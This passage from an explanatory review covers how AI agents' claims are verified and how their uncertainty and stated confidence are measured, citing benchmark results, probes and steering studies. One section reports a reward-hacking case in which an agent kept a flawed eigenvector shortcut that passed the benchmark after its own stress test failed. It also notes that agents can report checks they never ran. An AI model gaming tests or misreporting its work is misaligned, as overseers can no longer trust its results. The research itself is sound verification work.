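| Unverified | A check broke down, or all the evidence came from the record of the agent's actions |
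| Refuted | Conclusive evidence showed that the attempt broke a requirement |

An intermediate claim can't get a stronger verdict than the claims it depends on. The final claim is exempt because it has its own checks. For example, a program may work even if the explanation that comes with it is faulty.

#### Results on Terminal-Bench

Sun and colleagues tested the system on 445 recorded attempts at 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work. They rebuilt each attempt's final files by replaying its commands. The choice of attempt mattered only for the 36 tasks that had both passing and failing attempts.

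| Method | Successes on all 89 tasks | Successes on the 36 mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from the same language model | 74 | 24 |
| Best published scores, from another model | About 78 | About 28 |
| Certificates | 80 | 30 |
| Best possible | 86 | 36 |

The gain over the best published scores is only about two tasks. A tie for first place counted as a success if any tied attempt had passed, so someone who had to pick one attempt might do worse.

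Sun and colleagues used the certificates to trace the six misses. In two tasks, the system verified a failing attempt because it relied on files that the agent itself had changed. In two others, it refuted the only passing attempt because it read an instruction too literally. In the last two, it couldn't run the decisive checks, one of which needed an image model that wouldn't run in the test environment.

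The verifier can also return failed checks to an agent that is still working. With this feedback, the same agent solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks instead of 63, 11 of 12 FrontierMath problems instead of 8, and 45 of 50 security tasks instead of 37. The process took about ten times as long, and Sun and colleagues have not yet run a comparison using the same amount of computing, so some of the gain may come from the extra work rather than the checks.

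#### A rewarded program that broke the requirement

One task asked for a fast program to find an eigenvector of a matrix A. An eigenvector is a direction v that A only stretches, by a factor λ, and the task required A·v and λ·v to be almost equal. The benchmark gave full marks to one program that used a shortcut for 2×2 matrices. For a matrix with top row (a, b), it returned v = (b, λ − a), which is correct in exact arithmetic.

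After testing 4,083 matrices, the executor found one that broke the shortcut. Its top row was (−5.4 × 10²³, −5.4 × 10²³) and its bottom row was (−0.53, 0.93). The true λ differs from a by only about half a unit, but near that size a computer can store only numbers about 67 million apart. The program therefore computed λ − a as 0 and returned v = (−1, 0), which gives

A·v = (5.4 × 10²³, 0.53)

λ·v = (5.4 × 10²³, 0)

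The 0.53 and the 0 don't match, so the program broke the stated requirement and the verdict was "refuted". The standard routine passed on the same matrix. The benchmark had missed the fault because its correctness tests used only one matrix of each size, and its speed test never checked the answers.

Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, earning the reward without doing the assigned task. It could also be an ordinary bug that appears only with extreme numbers, although the agent kept the shortcut after its own stress test reported a failure on a 2×2 matrix. Readers can confirm the fault without knowing the agent's motive, because the certificate includes the matrix.

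### An example record

The table is an illustration, with an imaginary hall and website. It shows what the agent could give the organisers for one claim.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The audience may bring food to their seats on Saturday |
| Probability | 90% |
| Reason for doubt | Missing knowledge: the hall may have special rules for this concert |
| Basis | The hall's "Your visit" page: "You are welcome to bring cold food to your seat" |
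| Check performed | The agent opened the page and compared this sentence with the claim |
| Result | Checked and supported for cold food on ordinary days; special rules not checked |
| Date | Monday, 10.15 a.m. |
| What would change the answer | A notice about Saturday's concert, or a different answer from the hall's manager |

The result field gives the check's outcome and its limits. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) requires a similar statement of what a record does not establish. The last field shows the organisers what to do if 90% isn't enough for them. A business might also want to name someone responsible for each claim, as *ProvenanceTrace* (2026) includes ownership alongside status and evidence.

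### Four statuses

A record needs to distinguish four situations, because each calls for a different response.

| Status | Example | What the organisers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Not checked | The agent remembers that the hall allows food but hasn't looked | Ask it to look |
| Checked and supported | The hall's website allows food | Rely on the claim, within the limits of the check |
| Checked and contradicted | The website bans food | Correct the claim |
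| Could not be checked | The website is down, or doesn't mention food | Try another source, or plan for both possibilities |

Some systems use fewer labels. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) labels each claim "confirmed", "refuted" or "uncertain" and gives it a confidence score. The organisers couldn't tell from "uncertain" alone whether the agent had tried and failed to find the policy or had never looked.

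A source that doesn't mention a claim hasn't contradicted it. Agent-as-a-Verifier treated missing evidence as a contradiction on a task that required a particular version of a program. A fault in the record had removed the line that gave the version number, so the system refuted a correct attempt. When Sun and colleagues switched to another language model, the system found other evidence of the version and verified the attempt.

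Supporting a general claim also takes more evidence than contradicting it. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, invent a firm whose policy requires a person to approve every email with an attachment that its agent sends outside the firm. One email without approval contradicts the claim that the agent followed this policy. To support the claim, an auditor needs a record of every such email and an approval for each. The agent may have sent emails it didn't log, so the auditor needs the mail server's records as well as the agent's log. If the auditor lacks the server's records and has found no violation, Zhao and colleagues call the claim undecidable. Similarly, an agent can report a check it never ran, so a status it writes itself needs a tool log to support it.

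### Where checks fall short

A check can be accurate and still support a false claim if the source is wrong. If the hall's website gives the wrong opening year, an agent can quote it accurately and still repeat the error. A second website adds little if it copied the first. The source can also be the agent's own mistake. In one task, an agent had to find the document that ranked fifth by similarity to a query, and it got the ranking wrong. Agent-as-a-Verifier checked the answer against that ranking and verified it.

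A check may also cover only part of a claim. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) lets an automatic check verify a claim only if the claim states exactly what the check tested. Under this rule, a log entry could verify "the agent ran the tests" but not "the booking page works".

The longer a report is, the less a reader learns from checking a fixed number of its claims. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) calculates this effect for checks that find no errors. Suppose a report is equally likely to contain no false claims or exactly two. If it has 10 claims and the reader checks 5 at random, the chance of missing both errors is (5 × 4)/(10 × 9), or 22%. Finding no errors therefore raises the probability that the report has none from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.22), or 82%. If the report has 80 claims, 5 clean checks raise it only to 53%, and the reader would have to check 40 to reach 80%. The number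 of claims checked is therefore of little use to a reader who doesn't know the total.

A status can also go out of date. If the hall changes its food policy on Thursday, Monday's record still describes Monday's page accurately, but the organisers shouldn't rely on it. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) keeps the claim, the evidence and the result of the check separate, so a system can add a contradiction later without erasing the earlier result. In Agent-as-a-Verifier, revising a claim marks every claim that depends on it as stale. If an agent had copied ten start times from one timetable and recorded it as their source, the system could flag all ten when the timetable was corrected.

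Checks also take time. Agent-as-a-Verifier needs tens of minutes to certify an attempt that took about three minutes to produce, so an agent with a hundred claims has to choose which ones to check.

Some claims can't be checked. Zhao and colleagues note that even complete records can't show what the person who approved an email understood or intended. Chen and colleagues point out that even open-ended writing, which raises a similar worry, often contains claims with definite answers. For example, a treatment plan can take many forms, but the dose in it is either safe or toxic. But nobody can look up the result of Saturday's coin toss in advance. The agent can only mark "the home choir will sing first" as "could not be checked", and the organisers have to plan using the 50% probability.

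## Can chance and ignorance be told apart in a language model?

When an agent can't check a claim, it is still useful to know whether a check could have helped. The entropy formula can't show this for a single deployed model, because with only one model the disagreement term is always zero. Researchers therefore use other models, other prompts or the model's internal activations instead.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues prove in *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) that the probabilities a model gives its answers are not enough to separate chance from ignorance. Suppose an agent gives heads a probability of 50%. If the coin is fair, the agent has nothing left to learn about the odds, but if the coin has two heads, it has one bit left to learn. A score calculated only from the 50% must be the same in both cases. The proof extends this to K possible answers by showing that, whatever probabilities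 the model gives, one possible true distribution matches them perfectly and another differs from them by at least log₂ K bits.

Their definition of ignorance compares the model with the truth instead of with other models:

total = entropy of the true answers (chance) + gap between the true probabilities and the model's (ignorance)

The gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra surprise from using the wrong probabilities. An agent can't calculate it without knowing the true probabilities, but researchers who know them can use it to test other methods.

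### Questions with one right answer

If a question has only one right answer, the chance term is 0 and the ignorance term is −log₂ of the probability the model gives that answer. Tomov and colleagues use this to explain why the usual methods do well on ordinary factual questions.

High entropy then guarantees ignorance. If there are two possible answers and the entropy is at least 0.88 bits, neither answer has a probability above 70%. The right answer therefore has a probability of at most 70%, so the model has at least −log₂ 0.7 = 0.51 bits of ignorance.

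Low entropy doesn't guarantee knowledge, because a model can be confidently wrong, but a good model can't make this mistake very often. If it assigns 95% probability to a wrong answer, the right one gets at most 5%, which means at least 4.3 bits of ignorance. Suppose the model averages 0.5 bits of ignorance over all questions and is at least 95% confident on 80% of them. Then at most 0.5/(4.3 × 0.8), or about 15%, of those confident answers can be wrong, though this calculation doesn't show which ones.

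Disagreement between several models works for a similar reason, because it can be high only when the entropy is high.

### Questions with several right answers

These guarantees disappear when a question has several right answers, since a model that knows all of them should spread its probability. To test how much this matters, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with known answer probabilities. They built two sets, MAQA\* (468 questions) and AmbigQA\* (2,553), from existing collections:

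1. A language model rewords each question to ask for exactly one answer, such as one component of the fire triangle, the three things a fire needs.
2. A program finds Wikipedia passages that contain both a keyword from the question and one of the accepted answers.
3. A second language model checks that each passage states the fact.
4. Each answer's share of the passages becomes its reference probability.

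For the fire triangle, the answer was heat in 31 passages, fuel in 32 and oxygen in 25. Each answer therefore gets a probability of roughly a third, and the chance term is 1.58 bits. Counts from two other large text collections produced similar probabilities.

An ensemble can mislead on the same question. Suppose one model always answers "heat", another "fuel" and a third "oxygen". Their disagreement is 1.58 bits, the maximum for three answers, so under the entropy formula all of the uncertainty counts as ignorance. But their average prediction gives each answer a probability of one third, which differs from the reference by only 0.01 bits.

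Tomov and colleagues tested six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They measured the fraction of question pairs in which a method gave the higher score to the question where the model was further from the reference. Guessing would give 0.5. The table shows the range across the six models. Each TriviaQA question has one right answer.

| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
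| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Repeated prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Linear regression on activations | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

Disagreement among models was the most consistent method on TriviaQA but did no better than guessing on MAQA\*. The result for repeated prompting is also discouraging, because Yadkori and colleagues designed it for questions with several answers. Larger models didn't help, as semantic entropy's score on MAQA\* fell from 0.69 to 0.52 across four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. Tomov and colleagues suggest that small models have often learned none of the answers, so their varied guesses do indicate ignorance.

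These scores depend on treating Wikipedia's proportions as the truth, which is harder to defend. Suppose one agent always answers "heat", while another picks heat, fuel, oxygen or water with equal probability. The first agent is always right, and the second is wrong whenever it answers "water", which is a quarter of the time. Under this definition, however, the first has about 2.7 bits of ignorance, because it never mentions fuel or oxygen, and the second has 0.4. The calculation assigns a probability of 1% to any answer an agent never gives. Semantic entropy rates the second agent as more uncertain, which is what a user would want, but it scores worse on the test as a result.

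This matters in practice because the versions of these models tuned to follow instructions gave a single answer to most questions, even when several were right. Tomov and colleagues count that as a failure to represent the answers. They acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models would match Wikipedia's proportions even with unlimited data. Their results are strong evidence that the usual scores can't measure how well a model knows the full range of answers, but weaker evidence that the scores can't be used to detect wrong answers.

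### Three versions of each question

Goloburda and colleagues tested whether the scores can be used to detect wrong answers. They built 539 sets of three questions, which GPT-5 drafted and people checked. Each set has one question with a single right answer, one with several, and one that is too vague to answer. For example, a clear question asks which Indo-Aryan language people mainly speak in the Jammu region (Dogri), and the vague version replaces "the Jammu region" with "that region". A question with several right answers asks for one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. The questions all have similar topics and short answers, so differences in the scores are less likely to come from something other than the source of doubt.

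They removed the most doubtful answers step by step and measured how much the accuracy of the remaining answers improved. A score of 1 means the method removed answers in the best possible order, and 0 means it did no better than a random order. The table compares semantic entropy with stated confidence.

| Model | Method | One right answer | Several right answers | Clear and vague questions mixed |
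|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Semantic entropy | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| | Stated confidence | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Semantic entropy | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| | Stated confidence | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Semantic entropy | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| | Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

Gemma was the only model for which semantic entropy became clearly worse at detecting errors when questions had several right answers. So the near-random scores on MAQA\* don't show that entropy stops detecting errors whenever a question has more than one right answer.

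Stated confidence was worst on questions with several right answers, but with Qwen it beat every other method when some questions were vague. That test counted any response to a vague question as wrong unless the model asked for clarification or declined to answer. Llama did so in 3.5% of cases, Qwen in 0.7% and Gemma never, probably partly because the prompt demanded a one-sentence answer and nothing else. Qwen's lower confidence on vague questions suggests that a model can detect that something is missing and still answer.

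No method was best for every model and every kind of question. Each method also produces a single number, so even a good one doesn't identify the source of the doubt. A model that gives each of four answers a 25% probability has an entropy of 2 bits, whether it has learned that all four are equally good or is guessing which one is right. An agent that searched whenever entropy was high would waste time in the first case, when it could already answer the question.

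### Two figures that rise and fall together

Separate figures for chance and ignorance are useful only if they carry different information. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested whether they do in image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. It applied the entropy formula to twelve methods that produce several predictions for each picture, for example by training several models. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the rank correlation between the two figures ranged from 0.78 to 0.99, where 1 would mean that both put the pictures in the same order. On CIFAR-10, a smaller collection, the correlation was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods.

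Some correlation is legitimate because ImageNet contains relatively few ambiguous pictures, which gives models less experience with them. Using a related formula, Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between an ordinary classifier's own uncertainty and an estimate from a detector of unfamiliar pictures, which shows that the two don't have to move together on these pictures. However, they had trained the detector on the same level of distortion that they used to test it, and its advantage disappeared at the next level.

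None of these tests involved a language model, so the correlations can't be carried over. Every picture comes with the same question, "what is this?", whereas researchers can reword a question to a language model and see how the answer changes. The clarification method measures disagreement between answers to reworded questions instead of between several models, so its two figures might be less closely related. The warning about the formula still applies. Its two parts always add up to the total, but that doesn't show that either part measures what it is supposed to measure. Anyone who reports both figures for a language model should also publish the correlation between them.

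### Looking inside the model

The proof by Tomov and colleagues covers only scores calculated from a model's answer probabilities. The model's activations might contain more information about whether its uncertainty comes from chance or ignorance. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024), Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues looked for this information with probes, small models trained to predict something from activations.

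They worked with single tokens. The text "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one correct continuation, whereas "Vänern is" has many. To label large numbers of tokens without human judges, they used a bigger model as a stand-in for the truth:

1. Find tokens that LLaMA 7B is unsure about, with an entropy between 2 and 3 bits.
2. Run the same text through LLaMA 30B or 65B.
3. If the larger model is almost certain, label the small model's doubt as ignorance. If the larger model is about as unsure as the small one, label the doubt as chance.
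4. Train a probe to predict the label from the small model's activations alone.

The probes reached an AUROC of 0.94 with the 30B model's labels and 0.93 with the 65B model's. The small model's entropy alone gave 0.54, so the probes were using information that entropy doesn't capture. They were trained only on Wikipedia articles, but still reached 0.79 to 0.88 on computer code, European Parliament proceedings and posts from question-and-answer sites.

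These results leave out borderline tokens, on which the larger model was only somewhat more certain. Including them lowered accuracy for the 65B labels from 85% to about 75%. The labels can also be wrong. If both models are uncertain about when a concert hall opened, the method labels that uncertainty as chance, although anyone could look up the date.

Tomov and colleagues also tried probes, which scored only 0.56 to 0.65 on questions with several answers. This is compatible with Ahdritz and colleagues' result because their probes predicted whether a token has one likely continuation, while Tomov and colleagues' predicted how far the model was from Wikipedia's proportions. The first task is easier and may be more useful. Entropy is a good sign of ignorance when a question has one right answer, so an agent could use a probe to find those questions and rely on entropy only for them. However,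 the probe would have to work on whole claims, and a claim such as "the hall opened in October 1998" contains many tokens.

Ahdritz and colleagues also tested a method that needs no larger model. They put a possible continuation in the prompt as a hint, repeated the original text, and measured whether the model became more certain. As in repeated prompting, only a model that lacks a fact should copy the hint. They first trained a small model on artificial questions marked as having fixed or random answers. It learned to copy hints only for the questions with fixed answers. On real text, the method reached an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.71 with LLaMA models and was close to guessing with Pythia models. A model can evidently learn the distinction when every question is clearly marked, but ordinary text rarely has such marks.

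A more recent approach covers in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. Suppose the organisers show the agent ten emails sorted into "urgent" and "not urgent" and ask it to sort another. It may be unsure because they sorted similar emails inconsistently, which is chance, or because ten examples don't reveal their rule, which is ignorance. Chung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning*, use the model's activations to represent the rule it has inferred, and estimate the chance part directly from that representation. They tested the method on artificial tasks that let them control chance and ignorance separately, and then on real datasets. The method doesn't require rewording prompts or changing how the model samples its answers. But it is designed for tasks learned from examples in the prompt, so it doesn't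 address a half-remembered opening date.

### Checking the split with two answers

Tomov and colleagues want developers to train models to represent uncertainty, instead of trying to extract it afterwards. One approach they mention is training on several independent answers to the same question. Such answers can also show whether a reported split is correct.

Suppose an agent gives heads a probability of 50% for each of 1,000 coins, and a researcher tosses each coin once. About 500 land heads if all the coins are fair. About 500 also land heads if they are all trick coins, half with two heads and half with two tails. The agent is calibrated either way, and the researcher can't tell the two situations apart. A second toss of each coin settles it:

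| Two tosses of the same coin | 1,000 fair coins | 1,000 trick coins |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, then heads | 250 | 500 |
| Heads, then tails | 250 | 0 |
| Tails, then heads | 250 | 0 |
| Tails, then tails | 250 | 500 |

Two flips of a fair coin differ half the time, while two flips of a trick coin always match. So about 500 of the pairs should differ if the agent said its doubt was all chance, and none should differ if it said its doubt was all ignorance.

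The same check works at other probabilities. Suppose an agent gives a 70% probability to each of 1,000 yes-or-no claims. If its doubt is all chance, two independent answers to each claim should differ for 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the claims. If they differ for only 10%, most of what the agent called chance was ignorance.

#### Letting the model cheat

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turned this into a training method. Their model learns to predict two independent answers to each question, and it sees the first before predicting the second. They compare this to a student looking at someone else's answer, which helps only if the student doesn't already know. The amount that the model's prediction improves therefore indicates its ignorance:

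ignorance = p × (probability after seeing the same answer − p)

Here p is the probability the model assigned to the answer before seeing it. For a fair coin, seeing "heads" leaves the probability of heads at 0.5, so the result is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. For a trick coin, seeing "heads" raises that probability to 1, so the result is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. If the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, the result equals the average squared error in p.

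The confidence score is the probability before divided by the probability after, which is 1 for the fair coin and 0.5 for the trick coin. Johnson and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated on pairs, the share of its answers that are impossible is at most 1 minus its average score. If an agent answers "heads" for every trick coin, the limit is 50%, which matches the half of those coins that can't land heads.

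They tested the method on pictures that had each been labelled by more than 50 people, so they knew how much people disagreed about each one. The best version's ignorance estimates had a calibration error of 0.009, compared with 0.039 for a group of eight separately trained models. On harder versions of the pictures, the errors were 0.011 and 0.134. The group's ignorance estimates stayed about as low as before, although its predictions had become much worse.

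Johnson and colleagues' language test was much smaller. They trained a model with 19 million parameters to make true statements about the digits of π, such as whether a digit is even or how it is spelled. There are many true statements about each digit, but the model had seen later digits less often and knew them less well. False statements were generally slightly rarer than the limit allowed, and filtering by the confidence score worked at least as well as grouping answers by meaning. The score should never exceed 1, but in rare cases it reached about 10,000, mostly when the model had produced a malformed sentence. They attribute this to the difficulty of calibrating predictions over every possible pair of sentences. That difficulty would be a bigger problem for an agent that writes long reports.

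#### Higher-order calibration

In *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) extend the check from two answers to any number. Their predictor gives a mixture of probabilities instead of a single one. For the 1,000 coins, it might predict "all 50%" or "half 100% and half 0%". The predictor is higher-order calibrated if, among the cases that get the same prediction, the true probabilities have exactly that mixture. They prove, without any assumptions about how the data arose, that its chance figure then equals the average true chance in the group.

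Two answers per question are not always enough to check a mixture. Suppose 500 of the coins are fair and 500 are trick coins. About 750 pairs will agree, and the average chance, measured as entropy, is 0.5 bits. If all the coins are bent instead, with half landing heads 85% of the time and half 15%, about 745 pairs will agree, but the average chance is 0.61 bits. More tosses of each coin would separate these cases. Alternatively, the researcher can replace entropy with p(1 − p), a simpler measure of chance that can be estimated from two answers. It averages about 0.13 in both cases.

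The guarantee is also limited to groups of claims. An agent could correctly report that half the coins are fair without being able to identify any of the fair ones.

#### Where a second answer comes from

The second answer must come from observing the world or from someone who knows, not from the agent. Sampling the agent again would make its ignorance look like chance. An agent that is unsure whether the hall opened in 1997 or 1998 will often contradict itself when asked twice, but someone who checks the hall's opening records twice will find the same year.

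Ahdritz and colleagues suggest asking several experts, such as two doctors who independently judge whether an X-ray shows a bone that needs a cast. The doctors will often differ if the X-rays are ambiguous, but they will agree if the X-rays are clear and only the model is uncertain. Another option is to train a small model on repeated answers from a larger one, which can supply as many as needed. The check then shows what the small model has failed to learn from the larger one, including any of the larger model's mistakes.

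Some events, such as Saturday's weather or a patient's recovery, happen only once. Suppose an agent gives a 30% chance of rain but can't distinguish days when rain is impossible from days when it could go either way. One outcome per day can never show whether that 30% reflected chance or ignorance.

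## What does a model's stated confidence track?

However an agent arrives at its doubts, a language model writes them into the report, usually as a number or a phrase such as "I think" next to each claim. Suppose the agent writes that it is 90% sure the hall opened in October 1998. The 90% could be an estimate of the chance that the date is right, a sign of how ready the agent is to put the date in the programme, or a habit of phrasing learned from text in which people who answer questions usually sound sure.

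If stated confidence is an estimate of whether the date is right, it should be lower for wrong dates than for right ones. If it reflects the agent's readiness to print the date, it should predict whether the agent prints it. If it is a habit, it should depend more on how someone asks than on the claim. Researchers have found some evidence of all three in models without special confidence training.

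### Right and wrong answers

Recent frontier models tend to state higher confidence when they are right. On 99 trivia questions, Meyer and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash, although the models made only eight and nine errors, respectively. The difference is harder to see in longer text. When DeepSeek Flash wrote 100 claims about people's lives, its confidence averaged 92% for the claims Wikipedia supported and 83% for the five Wikipedia contradicted.

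Larger tests show big differences between models. The table lists accuracy and Brier scores from *ConfidenceBench* (2026) and adds the Brier score each model would get if it always stated its overall accuracy as its confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.76 | 0.103 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 (standard) | 0.77 | 0.117 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.69 | 0.213 | 0.21 |
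| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.55 | 0.367 | 0.25 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 did much better than they would have by giving the same confidence for every claim. Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than that, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did far worse, so its stated confidence would mislead anyone who took it literally.

Comparing confidence between models is even riskier, because the least accurate model can be the most confident. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked models to match texts to their authors. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time, and its confidence averaged 67%. The corresponding figures were 63% and 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 25% and 86% for the much older GPT-4o.

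More capable models aren't reliably better at giving their right answers higher confidence than their wrong ones. On medical cases, *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.92 for GPT-5, 0.87 for the small GPT-4.1 nano and 0.79 for the larger GPT-4.1 mini. The test had only 108 questions and these models made four to six errors each, so the order could easily change. GPT-5.5 got every question right, with an average confidence of 79%.

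### Stated against internal confidence

A model's stated confidence can be wrong even when it matches the model's internal confidence, because the internal confidence may be wrong too. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two in 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight tasks with fixed options, the paper measures stated confidence by the model's own rating from 0 to 10, and internal confidence by the token probability of the chosen option.

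Across individual questions, the correlation averaged only 0.135. Averages for whole tasks and models correlated much more strongly, at 0.48, but an agent has to decide about one claim at a time. The correlation on individual questions is low partly because many models use only the top of the scale. An agent that rates every claim 9 or 10 can't show that it half remembers the opening date but is certain of the address. Models tuned to follow instructions gave higher ratings than the untuned versions and were worse calibrated.

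Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a lossy channel, which loses much of the internal signal before it reaches the reader. Adding remarks such as praise or criticism to the prompt raised the ratings without bringing them closer to the token probabilities, which also gives the habit explanation some support. However, a low correlation between stated confidence and token probabilities doesn't show which is wrong. Token probabilities are often badly calibrated themselves, and in tuned models they cluster near 100%.

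### Readiness to commit

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested whether stated confidence is a better guide to what a model will do than to whether it is right. The experiment has three steps:

1. The model answers a question.
2. A separate prompt asks how confident it is in that answer. Nothing so far mentions a later decision.
3. The model sees its answer again and either commits, which sends the answer to an imaginary user, or abstains, which sends "I don't know".

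Kumaran then calculated two AUROCs from the same stated confidence, one for predicting the decision and one for predicting whether the answer was correct. Stated confidence predicted the decision better, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. For confidence based on token probabilities, there was no reliable difference between the two. The eight models included GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, so the result isn't limited to small open models, but none of the eight was among the most capable models of 2026.

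A gap like this can arise even if stated confidence is an honest estimate. Suppose an agent gives half its answers 80% confidence and the other half 40%, and is calibrated at both levels. It commits to every answer at 80% and abstains on the rest. Its confidence predicts its decisions with an AUROC of 1 but predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.71, because a fifth of the answers at 80% are wrong and two fifths of the answers at 40% are right.

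Kumaran subtracted the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. In the four models that answered without written reasoning, token probabilities predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, so the subtraction should remove most of the information about correctness in stated confidence. The remainder still predicted decisions, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median for correctness was 0.49, no better than guessing. Subtracting the part of token probabilities that stated confidence could predict left a signal that predicted both correctness (0.69) and decisions (0.63).

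So part of stated confidence goes along with the model's decisions but has little to do with the truth. That part could reflect readiness to commit or a mistaken belief. An organiser who misremembers the opening date will say she is sure of it and will also print it, so her confidence predicts her decision even though the date is wrong. Kumaran accepts that a badly calibrated estimate can still count as confidence. Under either explanation, someone reading the agent's report has the same practical problem, since 90% may mean only that the agent would stand by the claim.

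The subtraction is less convincing for the four models that write out their reasoning. Their uncertainty is spread over a long chain of text, and the token probabilities at the final answer capture little of it. In four of the seven comparisons available, stated confidence predicted correctness better than those probabilities did.

#### Does confidence cause the decision?

Kumaran and other researchers had already tried changing confidence inside a model to see whether its decisions changed too. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, they used a technique called steering on Gemma 3 27B. A model's activations at each stage of processing are a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists across 25 questions on which token probabilities strongly favoured an answer over abstaining, and separately across 25 questions on which the preference for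 an answer was weak. They subtracted one average from the other, then added multiples of the difference to the activations while the model worked on new questions.

The model abstained on 28% of questions without steering, 66.5% when steered most strongly towards low confidence, and 7% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. This is good evidence that internal confidence affects the decision to abstain, at least in this model. The model answered nearly three times as many questions under the strongest high-confidence steering as under the strongest low-confidence steering, yet its accuracy on those it answered was only slightly lower, at 54% rather than 59%. The extra abstentions under low-confidence steering therefore removed about as many right answers as wrong ones.

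The experiment doesn't show that stated confidence has any such effect, because the difference came from token probabilities. In all four models studied, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities, but that is only a correlation.

Kumaran came closer in the later study by taking the difference between answers with high and low stated confidence and removing the part it shared with token probabilities. Pushing Gemma 4 31B towards low confidence in this way made it abstain more. Pushing it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because it already seldom abstained. Kumaran proposes that the stated number and the decision both come from the same internal state, not that writing "90%" makes a model commit.

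### When the model forms its confidence

If that state exists, it should be there before anyone asks for a number. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) looked for it mainly in Gemma 3 27B. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break after an answer can't depend on a request that comes later.

In the clearest test, the researchers copied the activations at that line break from a question with low stated confidence into a question with high stated confidence. The stated confidence dropped, although the question and the answer stayed the same. Copying from another high-confidence question caused no drop. The model had therefore evaluated its answer while producing it and retrieved the result later. The stored activations also explained variation in stated confidence that token probabilities didn't. The number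 depends on the particular answer, which counts against it being only a habit of phrasing.

Kumaran found that a model's activations just after it answers contain more information about whether it will later commit to the answer than about whether the answer is correct. In Gemma 4 31B, probes on these activations predicted commitment with an AUROC of 0.94, but correctness with only 0.66. At that point the model had not yet seen the option to abstain.

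### Accuracy and confidence as separate directions

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, asked how a model's internal information about its accuracy relates to the confidence it states. They used three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models, and trained two probes on each. Their probes are weighted sums of the activations:

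reading = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

The a's are the activations and the w's are weights, chosen to bring the reading as close as possible to a known quantity. The accuracy probe was fitted to the share of 50 attempts at a question that the model got right, and the confidence probe to the confidence the model stated when asked only for that. In Qwen2.5 7B, the accuracy reading had a correlation of 0.80 with the true share, even though the prompt never mentioned confidence. The model's activations therefore contain a fairly good estimate of how likely it is to succeed.

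A probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and cosine similarity compares two directions. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine similarity between the accuracy and confidence probes stayed below 0.04. Suppose the activations were just two numbers, and the accuracy probe read the first and the confidence probe the second. Adding 3 to the second number would raise stated confidence without changing the accuracy reading.

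Steering confirmed that the confidence direction affects what the model writes. On mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B stated an average confidence of 45% without steering. Strong steering one way lowered this to 18%, and equally strong steering the other way raised it to 86%.

Two quantities can be related even if their directions are at right angles. In the two-number example, if both numbers are higher for easy questions, stated confidence will still be higher when the model is more accurate. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also almost always nearly at right angles. Miao and Ungar compared sets of ten directions too, and found them about as far apart as random sets. But when they defined each direction as a difference between averages, as in steering, the similarity reached 0.26, so "unrelated" is slightly too strong.

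#### Reasoning and confidence in one reply

The similarity of 0.26 came from prompts that asked only for a confidence rating. When the prompt also asked the model to solve the problem, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, meaning that higher confidence went with lower accuracy. Miao and Ungar call this reasoning contamination and suggest that the model mistakes its effort on a hard problem for a sign that it is doing well.

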